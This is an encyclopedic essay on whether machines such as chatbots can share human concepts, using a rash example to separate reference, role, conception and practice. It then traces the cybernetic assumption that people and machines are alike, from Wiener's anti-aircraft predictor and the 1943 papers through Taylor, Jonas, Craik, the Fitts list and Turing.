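# Whether machines can share human concepts, and the cybernetic assumption that people and machines are alike

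## What it would mean for a person and a machine to share a concept

A concept is a unit of thought. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses the concepts of birds and flying, and can use either one in other thoughts. People sort things under concepts, recall what they know about things of that sort, and count on other people to have the same concepts when they talk. Many people now also talk with chatbots, which are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. If a patient types that she has a rash and a medical chatbot asks whether it itches, does the program have her concept of a rash, or does it only handle the word well? The answer matters wherever people and machines work on a common task. For example, a nurse who reads "no rash" on a screen will act on it.

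Part of the disagreement about this comes from the words "concept" and "share", each of which people use in several ways.

### What a concept is

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), psychologists tend to use "concept" to mean an internal representation, such as an image or stereotype, and logicians to mean a set of objects, while philosophers of mind have proposed that concepts are properties, rules of inference or abilities to tell things apart. In *Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2023) reduce the main options to three. The default view in cognitive science is that a concept is a mental representation, something in the mind that stands for something else, roughly as a word does. Some philosophers instead take a concept to be an ability, so having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them. Others take concepts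 to be abstract meanings that thinkers grasp.

What it means to share a concept depends on what concepts are. If they are representations, two people share one when each has a copy of the same type of representation, as two printed pages can each have a copy of the word "chair". If concepts are abilities, people share one when they can do the same things, and if concepts are abstract meanings, when they grasp the same meaning. Margolis and Laurence report the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that it can make perfect sense to say a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even though nothing in its program represents that rule. Someone who looks for representations will conclude that the computer lacks this thought, while someone who looks for abilities has less reason to.

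Here, a concept is the mental or internal unit with which a thinker thinks about a kind, a property or a thing. Capitals mark concepts, so RASH is the concept, "rash" is the word, and a rash is the thing on the skin. Many theorists add that a thinker must be able to recombine concepts freely, a requirement called systematicity.

### Content, cognitive significance and conception

The content of a concept is what it refers to, so two concepts have the same content if they refer to the same things. Nicholas Shea points out in his 2024 entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that what a concept "picks out" can mean either what it refers to or what a thinker applies it to on some occasion. When a tired doctor mistakes a bruise for a rash, she applies RASH to a bruise. This is a mistake because her concept still refers to rashes.

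Cognitive significance is the way a concept presents its object to the thinker. A reader can learn something from being told that Eric Blair was George Orwell, but not from being told that Orwell was Orwell. Two concepts have the same cognitive significance when it is immediately obvious to the thinker that they refer to the same thing. For a dermatologist, "shingles" and "herpes zoster" may well express a single concept, but a patient who doesn't know that they name the same disease has a separate concept for each and can worry about having both.

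That definition covers one thinker at a time and has to be extended to cover two. The philosopher Brian Loar imagined two people who watch a man on television and also see him every morning on the train, without realising that he is the same man. One of them says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on the screen, and the other thinks of the man on the train. They have the same man in mind, but the listener has still misunderstood the remark, so sharing the same content is not always enough for understanding.

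A conception is the body of beliefs, examples and images that a thinker connects with a concept. Shea's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces how psychologists' accounts of its contents have changed over decades. The oldest proposal was a definition, a list of conditions that every instance meets. Eleanor Rosch replaced it with the prototype, a set of typical features, after finding that people classify atypical instances more slowly and less accurately. Others proposed that people store a few remembered examples, or a small theory of what causes the visible features. Most researchers now accept that people use all of these. For RASH, the prototype might be a red, itchy patch, the remembered example last summer's encounter with nettles, and the theory that something has irritated or infected the skin. None of these determines in any simple way what the concept refers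 to. How people sort things and what their concepts refer to are separate questions, though researchers once hoped that definitions would answer both.

Machery (2026) draws the line between concept and conception differently in *Concepts at the Interface*, a review of Shea's book of the same title. Shea treats a concept as a label in working memory that gives access to stored information, whereas Machery identifies concepts with bodies of information. On Machery's approach, a doctor and a patient who know different things about rashes may have partly different concepts, whereas Shea would say they have one concept and two conceptions. Machery also questions where the stored information ends. Thinking about cats can make someone think about poetry, so Shea needs a way to exclude poetry from the information that belongs to CAT. This is a fair worry, and it applies to every attempt to measure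 whether two conceptions match, because someone has to decide which associations count. The distinction still seems worth keeping, because without it a patient who learned something new about rashes would, strictly speaking, now be thinking about something else.

### One word, four users

Take four users of the word "rash": a dermatologist, a layperson who has had a few rashes, a person blind from birth, and a medical chatbot that works only with text. (Many current assistants also accept photographs. Leaving these out makes the comparison harder for the machine.)

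A layperson may believe that rashes are red, while a dermatologist knows that many look brown, purple or grey on dark skin. They can disagree only because both are thinking about the same thing, so their concepts have the same content even though their conceptions differ. Such differences are common among people, who can be badly wrong about a kind of thing and still think about it, like the person in a well-known philosophical example who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles.

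The layperson and the blind person differ in another way. Both know the itch, the heat and the raised skin, and both stop scratching and ask for advice, but the blind person has no visual image of redness and knows the colour of rashes from what others have said. The dermatologist also has training that the blind person lacks, though a patient who has had eczema for thirty years may know more than the doctor about how her own rash begins. They combine what they know in the consultation, when the patient describes the rash and the doctor examines it.

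The chatbot has most in common with the dermatologist's textbooks. If a user mentions a rash and a fever, it can produce the question a doctor would ask over the telephone, which is whether the rash fades when a glass is pressed against it. It has plenty of medical information but has never examined any skin, so it is almost the opposite of the layperson, who has experience but little of the information.

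The comparison between the chatbot and the blind person is the most instructive, because neither has ever seen red and both depend on other people's words for the colour of rashes. Anyone who denies that the chatbot has the concept RASH solely because it has never seen a rash would have to deny it to the blind person too, and few would want to do that. An argument that the chatbot lacks the concept therefore needs to rest on some other difference. For example, the blind person can feel touch, itch and pain, has a body that can get a rash, and grew up among people who treated rashes. The point in dispute is whether the chatbot's internal states refer to rashes at all, so we cannot assume in this example that they do.

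### Four things that "sharing" can mean

These comparisons turn on different things, and each gives a different sense to the claim that two users share a concept.

1. Same reference. Both concepts refer to rashes, whatever else is true of them.
2. Same role in thought. The same kinds of cause bring the concept into play, and the same kinds of inference and action follow. News of a rash leads both users to wonder about allergies and to look for other symptoms.
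3. Similar conception. The beliefs, examples and images overlap to a considerable degree.
4. Same place in a practice. Both users take part in the activity in which the word does its work (here the reporting, examining and treating of rashes), and others hold them to the same standards when they use it.

The dermatologist and the layperson share RASH in the sense of reference, but much less in the sense of conception. Role and conception overlap, because part of what people know about a kind is a readiness to draw inferences, but they differ. A medical database and a chatbot might both store the fact that a rash with fever can signal meningitis. If only the chatbot asks the urgent question when a user reports both symptoms, the two share the stored information but not the role. Similarity of conception also comes in degrees, so one can consistently answer "yes" about reference and "up to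 a point" about conception. On one view that Shea reports in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, ordinary communication succeeds when speakers think of the same thing and share some of the conceptions that matter in the context.

Sharing a place in a practice requires something the other three leave out. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, treats understanding as an ability that people exercise in activities with a purpose. He would not say that someone knows where Amsterdam is if they can answer "In the Netherlands" but can't find either place on a map. He also expects speakers to justify what they say and to answer objections. A chatbot may ask the right question about the glass, but it is unclear whether it answers for its advice as a doctor does.

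### How a machine comes to use the word

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and developers first train it to predict text. Given the start of a sentence, the network assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The training procedure compares this prediction with the piece that actually came next, adjusts the numbers slightly to make that piece more probable, and repeats this over a huge amount of text. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, stresses that most models are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text, so they have to compress it, for instance by modelling regularities in it. The resulting model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of good dialogue, then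 have it produce answers, score them, and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human judges, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Post-training therefore adds a standard besides likeness to existing text, namely whether the output is helpful, correct or successful. Philosophers disagree about how much that addition matters for concepts.

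They also disagree about what a machine would need to have a human concept. Some hold that a machine has the concept if one of its internal states plays the same role in its processing as the concept plays in human thought. Others hold that no internal state is about rashes without the right kind of connection to rashes, for example through perception or action. Social externalists hold that what a person's concept refers to depends partly on what the word means in the community, and some of them argue that chatbots can acquire human concepts by using human words. Philosophers who follow Ludwig Wittgenstein hold that words have their use in shared activities and reactions, so a machine could have the concepts only by taking part in them. These positions can be combined. Søgaard argues that the reference of colour concepts is naturally fixed by internal structure, and that of proper names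 by chains of communication.

### The parity assumption

All four positions use one vocabulary for people and machines, even where the conclusion is that the machine falls short. They rest on the assumption that people and machines can be described, compared and treated in the same terms. This assumption entered science and engineering in the 1940s with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. This reference calls it the "parity assumption", which is not an established term. The assumption comes in three strengths, and accepting one does not require accepting the next.

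Parity of method is the claim that one method of description fits both people and machines. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wrote that "a uniform behavioristic analysis is applicable to both machines and living organisms". Their method relates an object's inputs to its outputs and ignores its internal organisation, so it cannot show that people and machines are alike inside. When they did compare the insides, they found "deep differences". They also accepted that the common method might not serve indefinitely, since a qualitative difference between organisms and machines might still appear. Asking whether a person and a machine share a concept requires at least this much parity. Nobody can measure whether a person and a model have similar conceptions of rashes without giving both comparable tasks, or say that their concepts have the same reference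 without a single account of reference.

Parity of mind is the stronger claim that the same organisation suffices for the same mental state, whatever the material. Philosophers call this functionalism. Stokhof explains that, on this view, brain tissue and code running on silicon can both realise a representation. Anyone who infers "this machine has RASH" from "this state plays the role of RASH" relies on this claim. A critic can accept every behavioural comparison and still reject that inference, arguing that a concept requires a body, experience, or a history of contact with the world.

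Parity of standing means that a machine can have the same place in a team as a person. Matching a person's abilities would not be enough to give it that place. Stokhof observes that we can compare a runner's speed with a cheetah's, but the cheetah's greater speed does not make it a rival, because there is no established sport in which the two compete. Greenberg and Marble, in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023), hold that people engage socially with almost everything they interact with, but that machines, unlike animals, do not share the experiential side of sociality. Yet a place in a team may not require a human kind of mind. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post in a forum for specialists in human-machine teaming, reports that some researchers think AI agents cannot be teammates because they lack robust mental models and have little self-awareness, while others reply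 that search-and-rescue teams already pair people with dogs. The dog has a place in the team, but not a person's place, since it can find someone under the rubble but no one asks it to defend its judgement. Whether a machine can share a concept, in the sense of sharing a practice, depends on how far it would have to defend its own judgement. Even if it can never have a person's place in a team, its concepts might refer to the same things as ours.

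## How cybernetics came to describe people and machines in the same terms

On 20 September 1940, as German bombers attacked Britain, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and offered to help. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) begins its history of Wiener's work with this letter. The project that followed gave engineers a practical reason to describe people and machines in the same terms, because the target was a piloted aircraft and a person also aimed the gun.

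### The anti-aircraft predictor

A shell took up to twenty seconds to reach the height of an aircraft. *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015) explains that by then the target could be two miles from where the gunner had seen it. The gunner therefore had to aim at where the aircraft was going to be. The simplest way to predict this was to extend the aircraft's course in a straight line. This worked well enough against heavy bombers, which flew slowly and fairly straight, but not against fighters, which dodged.

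In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) argues that one could predict the path of even a dodging pilot. Too sharp a turn would make the pilot faint or break up the plane. The controls take time to change the plane's direction, and longer to change its position. A frightened pilot is also likely to fall back on the manoeuvres he learned in training. His path is therefore irregular but not random, so statistics can be used to predict it.

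In simplified form, the method adds up the aircraft's recent positions, each multiplied by a weight. A straight-line forecast, the easiest case, gives the latest position a weight of 2 and the one before it −1, so an aircraft that was at 100 metres and is now at 110 should next be at 120. Wiener and his partner, the engineer Julian Bigelow, instead chose the weights that minimized the average squared error, given the statistics of the flight. They found that they had to compromise, because the better the apparatus followed a smooth curve, the more violently it reacted to small bumps in a rough one.

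The designers also had to model the gunner. Radar pointed some guns directly, but usually a person did it, and Wiener wrote that the designers had to know this person's characteristics, such as how long he took to react and how far he overshot, to build them into the mathematics. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the same title as Galison's essay, describes the result as a single system in which pilot and gunner are both servomechanisms, devices that correct their own errors. If the aircraft rocked from side to side every two seconds, the analysis was the same whether the cause was the pilot, the design of the plane or the wind.

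Bigelow, who was also a pilot, built an apparatus to collect data. A white spot of light travelled round the walls of a room and jumped at each corner, and a volunteer tried to catch it with a red spot, using a joystick that responded late. Historians disagree about whom the volunteer represented. Malapi-Nelson says he was a gunner chasing a plane, and reports that Galison says he was another pilot. Malapi-Nelson has the better evidence, since he relies on Bigelow's own explanation in records from 1941. The question can arise because the apparatus recorded how a person's hand corrects an error, and that record would look much the same for a gunner or a pilot.

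The volunteers were remarkably consistent. When the predictor predicted one second ahead, a visiting supervisor called its behaviour "positively uncanny", and the head of the funding section joked that he would saw through the table legs to look for hidden wires. But a shell took twenty seconds to reach its target, so one second was not much use. According to Najafi and Galison, the predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and data from one pilot was a poor guide to another. Wiener himself reported that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved flight. The experiment shows that a person doing a narrow task under pressure is regular enough for a machine to anticipate him briefly, but not whether he and the machine arrive at the movement in the same way.

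### Negative feedback, with numbers

Wiener and Bigelow concluded that feedback, as engineers call it, is extremely important in voluntary movement. In negative feedback, a system measures the difference between where it is and where it should be, and uses it to correct itself. Suppose a gun points 10 degrees to one side of its target. At each step, the mechanism measures the error and turns the gun back by *k* times that error. Each step therefore multiplies the error by (1 − *k*), so after *n* steps the error is 10 × (1 − *k*)ⁿ degrees. The table gives the error for three values of *k*, with a minus sign when the gun has swung past the target.

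| Step | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −33.75 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 50.63 |

With *k* = 0.5 the gun approaches the target from one side. With *k* = 1.5 it overshoots every time, but by less and less, and settles. With *k* = 2.5 each correction overshoots so far that the new error is bigger than the old one, and the swings grow without limit. The gun settles whenever *k* is between 0 and 2. At exactly 2 it swings forever between 10 degrees on one side and 10 degrees on the other.

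Delay makes the system less stable. Suppose each correction uses the error from one step earlier, as it might if the gunner needs a moment to react. With *k* = 1.5, which settled before, the errors now run 10, 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36.25, and the swings keep growing because the gunner is correcting an error that has already changed. Anyone designing such a system has to know the gunner's reaction time as exactly as the motor's speed.

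Wiener and Bigelow then asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness makes people overshoot in this way when they try to pick something up. Rosenblueth at once named purpose tremor, which often went with injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. In their 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a patient with this tremor and compare him to a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots further at each turn. He shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass comes nearer, and the water spills. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener describes the opposite fault in patients with syphilis of the nervous system who have lost the sense of where their limbs are. Unless they can watch the hand, no report of the error reaches the brain, and they can't pick up the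 pencil.

This was better evidence than a loose likeness between brains and machines, because Wiener and Bigelow had predicted from the engineering what a fault would look like before they asked about the illness. But it was a single comparison, and many mechanisms can produce growing swings. The three men only "venture to suggest" that the cerebellum controls feedback in purposeful movement.

### What the 1943 paper says about people and machines

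Rosenblueth and colleagues built a general classification of behaviour around this idea. They defined behaviour as any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings, and then divided it four times.

1. *Active or passive.* In active behaviour the thing itself supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which only steers energy that comes from the air.
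2. *Purposeful or random.* Purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The goal is a final state in which the thing stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock fails this test, although someone made it for a purpose, because there is no final state towards which it runs. A torpedo that seeks its target passes.
3. *With feedback or without.* In feedback behaviour, signals from the goal modify the action while it is going on. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast for that, so it is purposeful without feedback in this sense.
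4. *Predictive or not.* An amoeba follows a source, while a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting two paths, the target's and the stone's.

They suggest that people may differ from other mammals partly because people can make predictions of a much higher order. This is typical of the paper because it treats a difference between kinds of creature as a difference of degree, on a scale that also includes machines.

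"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" compares organisms and machines more cautiously than its reputation suggests. It calls the behavioural analysis of the two "largely uniform", but the same sentence notes the deep differences inside them. The paper calls the study of the inside "functional", which can mislead a modern reader, since today's functionalists set aside what a system is made of.

The differences they list are physical. Organisms consist mainly of large, complex molecules such as proteins, and machines mainly of metal. Machines get much of their power from doing things very fast in sequence, while organisms do many things at once. A television receiver of the time scanned an image one point at a time, at some 20 million points a second, while a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working at the same time. The three men expected a robot built with the parts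 of their day to be strong and fast but to have only rudimentary learning and memory.

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the paper. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, holds that it erased the difference between machines, animals and people. *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact* argues that a uniform analysis of behaviour reduces neither organisms to artefacts nor artefacts to organisms. The paper's wording favours the second reading except in its treatment of purpose. It defines teleological behaviour, meaning behaviour directed at an end, as behaviour controlled by negative feedback. If that definition is complete, the torpedo has everything that teleology requires.

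### Nerve cells as logical switches

The other founding paper of 1943 dealt with the inside of the head. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts treated each nerve cell as a switch that either fires or doesn't. A cell fires if enough of the cells that excite it fired a moment before, and if no cell that inhibits it did. If a cell has two exciting inputs and needs both, it fires only when A *and* B have fired. If it needs only one, it fires when A *or* B has. An inhibiting input supplies *not*. McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of such cells can compute any expression of this logical kind, and they stated that networks equipped with a tape and suitable means of reading and writing can compute whatever a Turing machine can. (A Turing machine is the mathematician Alan Turing's idealised computer.)

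They also showed how a network might produce an illusion. If something cold touches the skin only for an instant, people feel heat, whereas longer contact feels cold. A few idealised cells with the right delays can reproduce this pattern. They wanted to explain human experiences in this way, by describing how the parts of a network are connected without mentioning what the parts are made of.

Wiener showed Pitts some modern vacuum tubes and explained that they were an ideal means of building these circuits in metal. In his view, a nerve cell's firing or not firing corresponds exactly to the choice between 0 and 1 in a binary computer, so the junction between nerve cells must also have an exact counterpart in the machine. This goes much further than saying that people and machines steer alike, because it concerns their internal organisation, where Rosenblueth and colleagues had found deep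 differences. Wiener's claim is compatible with those differences, since the same logical circuit can be built from proteins or from tubes. But to infer that the machine thinks what the person thinks, one must also assume that the logical circuit is the part that matters. This assumption is parity of mind, which functionalists later turned into a theory.

McCulloch and Pitts wrote that specifying the network of nerve cells would contribute everything that psychology could achieve. But they knew that their cells were idealised, and warned that a formally equivalent network does not factually explain how real nerve cells change when someone learns. According to Malapi-Nelson, the mathematician John von Neumann later used their networks as a model of the brain and found the limitations so grave that he looked for a different approach.

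### Wiener's *Cybernetics* and his reservations

In the winter of 1943–44, Wiener and von Neumann brought engineers, physiologists and mathematicians together at Princeton. Each group could already use ideas that another had developed further, and by the end of the meeting they agreed that someone should try to create a common vocabulary. Wiener says the engineers' language soon became "contaminated" with the terms of physiologists and psychologists. The field got its name in 1947, from the Greek for "steersman".

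The most important of the shared terms was "message". For Wiener, a message is a sequence of measurable events spread out in time, and it doesn't matter whether a wire, a lever or a nerve carries it. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* states that information is what travels round the loop in both organisms and machines, and that questions of energy are "immaterial". This was a considerable shift from 1943, when the first division in the classification depended on where the energy came from.

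Najafi and Galison report that the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring approached Wiener in November 1944 to ask which other mental abilities circuits could imitate. Wiener asked for a list, and Boring supplied fourteen items. The list later grew to include others, such as generalisation and abstraction. These two are close to what it takes to have a concept, since someone who learns what a rash is has to apply what they learned from a few cases to new ones. Nobody had built a machine that did this in any general way, so at this point the common vocabulary described a programme of research.

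Wiener himself had reservations about the comparison. Later in *Cybernetics*, he observes that people clear a computer between calculations, while a brain never comes close to erasing its past, so a brain's whole life corresponds to a single run of a machine. This matters for concepts because what a doctor thinks of when she hears "rash" depends on every rash she has seen. Wiener also doubted that the new methods would transform the social sciences as some of his friends hoped, since societies provide only short series of data and researchers influence the societies they study.

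Wiener's strongest reservations were moral. He feared that automatic machines would do to ordinary mental work what the first industrial revolution had done to manual labour, and he warned trade union leaders about it. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he called it a degradation to give a person a repetitive task that needs only a tiny part of his brain. A book chapter that Schultz (1999) posted to a mailing list describes a tension throughout Wiener's writing between these humanist values and the cybernetic point of view, and mentions that he refused to do military research after the war. The tension is real but isn't a contradiction, because someone can think that the same equations describe a gunner and a motor and still object to treating people as machines.

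### Taylor's objection about purpose

The philosopher Richard Taylor published the first thorough criticism of the definition of purpose in Philosophy of Science in 1950, and the same issue included a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener and a rejoinder by Taylor. Taylor thought the definition would count almost anything as purposeful. If a clock ran for years and broke down at midnight on New Year's Eve, it would have reached a final state that stood in a definite relation to another event, so stopping at midnight would count as its purpose. The same reasoning would give a purpose to a brick that fell off a building and killed someone in the street. A gambler could apparently give a roulette wheel a purpose by adding a lead weight to its rim.

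According to Najafi and Galison, Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted in their reply that the weighted wheel was purposeful, but pointed out that it is passive, while a guided missile is active. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a case that everyone would call purposeful, in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked whether an analysis of the car's behaviour would differ in any important way if mechanical sense organs and controls were driving it instead of a person.

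It would make very little difference to the man on the road, which is a good argument for using the same method in both cases. Either way, he should expect the car to turn when he turns. But the example assumes that the car is chasing him, and an observer may be able to see this only because he knows what drivers can want. Taylor made a similar point when he argued that it is difficult to say which of the many states a lifeless thing reaches is its goal without implicitly relying on human purposes. In his rejoinder, he conceded that he should have given his own account of purpose, and offered one in terms of belief and desire. He used "belief" broadly enough that someone whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

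Another difficulty concerns goals that don't exist. In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), the philosopher Israel Scheffler discussed a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole, waiting for a mouse, when there is no mouse to send signals or stand in any relation to the cat. A gunner who fires at a cloud while trying to hit an aircraft is in the same position. His mistake makes sense only if his concept TARGET has a content that goes beyond whatever is in front of him. A defender of the 1943 definition can answer that the goal is the state the system *would* reach if conditions were normal. That is probably the best answer available, but then someone has to say which conditions are normal, and the record of inputs and outputs alone doesn't settle that. Feedback explains how a system keeps to a target once it has one, but not what makes something the target.

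### Jonas's objection about need

The philosopher Hans Jonas raised a different objection in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). He distinguished between serving a purpose, as a torpedo does, and having one, as the crew that fires it does. Jonas agreed that the torpedo has something like a sense organ and muscles, and that feedback connects them. But he argued that in an animal, appetite or fear also connects perception and movement. A dog runs after a rabbit because it is hungry, not simply because the distance between them is greater than zero.

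Jonas traced hunger to the way living things exist. An organism has to keep taking in material from outside or it dies, so it has a stake in what happens to it. A machine exists just as well switched off as running. Jonas thought the torpedo has no aims of its own, however accurately it steers, because nothing goes well or badly for it.

The English psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby treated survival as a problem of control. An animal has to keep certain quantities, such as its temperature and blood sugar, within limits, and Ashby considered behaviour adaptive if it kept them there. In 1948 he built a machine, the homeostat, out of four connected units. When a reading drifted outside its limits, the machine switched its own connections at random until the readings were stable again. It could restore its own stability in this way without anyone specifying which connections to use.

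Jonas could fairly answer that Ashby chose the homeostat's limits. An animal whose vital readings stayed outside their limits would die, but the homeostat would only have its needles in the wrong place. The homeostat shows that a machine can copy the structure of a need, but Jonas's point is that copying the structure doesn't create the need. This may not rule out every machine, because a device that had to find its own energy and rebuild its own parts to go on existing would be harder to dismiss. In that case, his argument applies more to the machines of his time than to machines in general. Even if he is right, engineers can go on using the same equations for the dog and the torpedo, since he denies only that the equations fully describe what it is to want something.

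### Craik's human operator

To describe people and machines in the same terms, engineers needed a much weaker claim than the one philosophers were disputing. In Britain, the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik spent much of the war studying how people aim guns and follow moving targets. His *Theory of the Human Operator in Control Systems* was published in two parts in 1947 and 1948, after his death in 1945. It describes the operator as a chain of four links. The senses turn the gap between sight and target into nerve signals, much as a radar receiver turns it into a voltage. The brain uses past experience to work out a response likely to reduce the gap. The muscles amplify this weak signal into a strong movement, and the bones act as levers on the controls.

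Treating the operator as a component led to a discovery about people that nobody had made by simply watching them work. Craik found that people following a moving target correct their aim in separate jerks, about two a second, although they seem to adjust it continuously. Each movement finishes before the next correction takes effect. An engineer who assumed smooth correction would therefore design the gun wrongly. By the calculation in the earlier example, a person acting on information that is half a second old can make only fairly gentle corrections before the aim begins to swing.

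Craik's results hold for a person doing one thing, with one error to reduce. His theory leaves out the operator's ability to question whether the aircraft is friendly or refuse to fire. Craik knew that people do more than track, but he thought the operator and the predictor had more in common than the shape of their errors. His book *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) proposed that people think by running a small-scale model of reality in their heads, and that calculating machines and anti-aircraft predictors have the same ability to parallel events.

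### The Fitts list and Jordan's reply

Once engineers could describe people and machines in the same terms, they could ask which should do a given job. The best-known answer, now called the Fitts list, appeared in a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts.

| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
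| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing much information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The report compared people with the machines of its day, so it left open that later machines might overtake people at some of the listed abilities. Its format lasted, with each row naming an ability, such as storing information, on the assumption that a controller and a computer both have it to some degree. That assumption is plausible for speed and force, which we can measure in the same units in both, but much less obvious for memory. When a controller recalls that the pilot of an incoming plane sounded nervous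 last time, a count of stored items would hardly capture what she is doing.

The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan attacked the format in *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems* (1963). He asked why such lists had been of so little use to designers, and blamed an assumption he traced to Craik, that human and mechanical functions should be described in the same terms. Those terms are always the engineer's, and once a task has been described so exactly in engineering terms, someone can usually build a machine that does it better than a person. The comparison therefore favors machines from the start. People are left with the tasks that engineers haven't yet managed to describe, which are unlikely to make a good job.

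Jordan concluded that people and machines are complementary, not comparable. People are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible, so designers should ask how each can make up for what the other lacks. He added that people need work that interests them, a need the Fitts list omits because machines don't have it.

A defender of Fitts could reply that Jordan himself compares people and machines when he says that people are more flexible, and that designers can't decide how the two complement each other without knowing how they differ. This is a fair reply to Jordan's slogan, but it doesn't answer his main argument, which is about who chooses the scale for the comparison. On a scale designed for machines, a person will tend to look like a slow and unreliable machine. Tests of concepts have the same problem. A test that scores a doctor and a program on how many rashes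 they label correctly will miss whatever else the doctor does with the concept. Designers of human-machine teams still argue over how to divide the work.

### How far each author went

Whether there was a single cybernetic assumption depends on how unified the movement was. On Galison's account, as Najafi and Galison present it, the assumption was steadily widened from the enemy pilot to one's own gunner, and then to human intention in general. They say one reason it spread so easily is that, by the end of the war, thousands of engineers had worked with feedback and with "black boxes", devices whose behaviour is known but whose inner workings are not.

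Two recent dissertations describe conflicts within cybernetics. Lo (2024), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, argues that the transactions of the cybernetics conferences reveal conflicts between the disciplines, which help to explain why cybernetics achieved so little as a science. Lo also treats cybernetics and the theory of universal computers as separate traditions that influenced each other. Malapi-Nelson argues that the trouble was in the theory itself, because Ashby's attempt to count learning and adaptation as mechanical, together with von Neumann's doubts about modelling the brain, created tensions that cybernetics couldn't resolve. Such conflicts are compatible with a shared vocabulary, since people can use the same terms while disagreeing about what those terms commit them to. Even Wiener's friendly account of the Princeton meeting treats the common vocabulary as something still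 to be achieved.

The early writers on cybernetics made different claims about how people and machines are alike. Rosenblueth and colleagues claimed parity of method in 1943, and went beyond it only in their definition of purpose. Najafi and Galison think that Wiener had dropped such limits by 1950 and regarded human intention as no different from the self-regulation of machines. But in the sentence they quote from the reply to Taylor, people are no different from machines "as objects of scientific enquiry", which is still a claim about method. Wiener's remarks on nerve cells and computers lean towards parity of mind, but he didn't think the match was complete, since he observed that a brain never clears its past.

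McCulloch and Pitts went furthest towards parity of mind. Craik went nearly as far, expecting thought and prediction machines to work on a common principle. Later cyberneticists such as Gordon Pask extended the idea to concepts. Taylor and Jonas rejected parity of mind, Taylor because he thought purpose requires belief and desire, and Jonas because he thought it requires need. Fitts needed only parity of method, and Jordan thought that even this did harm when it was used to decide how to divide work between people and machines.

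None of them argued that a machine could have a person's standing in a team. The Fitts list comes nearest, since it treats people and machines as candidates for the same jobs, but giving a machine a job doesn't make it a colleague. Wiener, who did more than anyone to spread the common vocabulary, also worried the most about people being treated as parts of a machine.

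## The view that playing the same role in thought makes it the same concept

Mousetraps can be made of wood, plastic or steel, and all of them count as mousetraps because they catch mice. Concepts may also be defined by what they do. Suppose RASH is whatever does a certain job in a doctor's thinking, such as leading her from the sight of blotchy skin to questions about fever and new medicines. Then a machine has RASH if one of its internal states does the same job, whatever the machine is made of. This is the best argument for parity between human and machine minds, and it comes partly from attempts to test understanding through conversation.

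### Turing's game and Pask's conversations

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must work out which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) write that language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the test.

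Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a candidate about a sonnet the candidate has written, which compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. These answers connect winter with weather, compliments and holidays, and a student who had only memorised some facts about winter would probably miss one of these connections.

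In the 1970s, the English cyberneticist Gordon Pask built a theory of concepts, called conversation theory, around exchanges of this kind. It defines a concept as a procedure that produces or maintains a relation. The concept of a circle, for example, might be a procedure for keeping a pencil at a fixed distance from a point. In *New Order from Old*, Pask's student Pangaro (1988) borrows Pask's phrase "a dead carapace" for what remains when people treat a concept as a fixed object and forget the process of comparison behind it.

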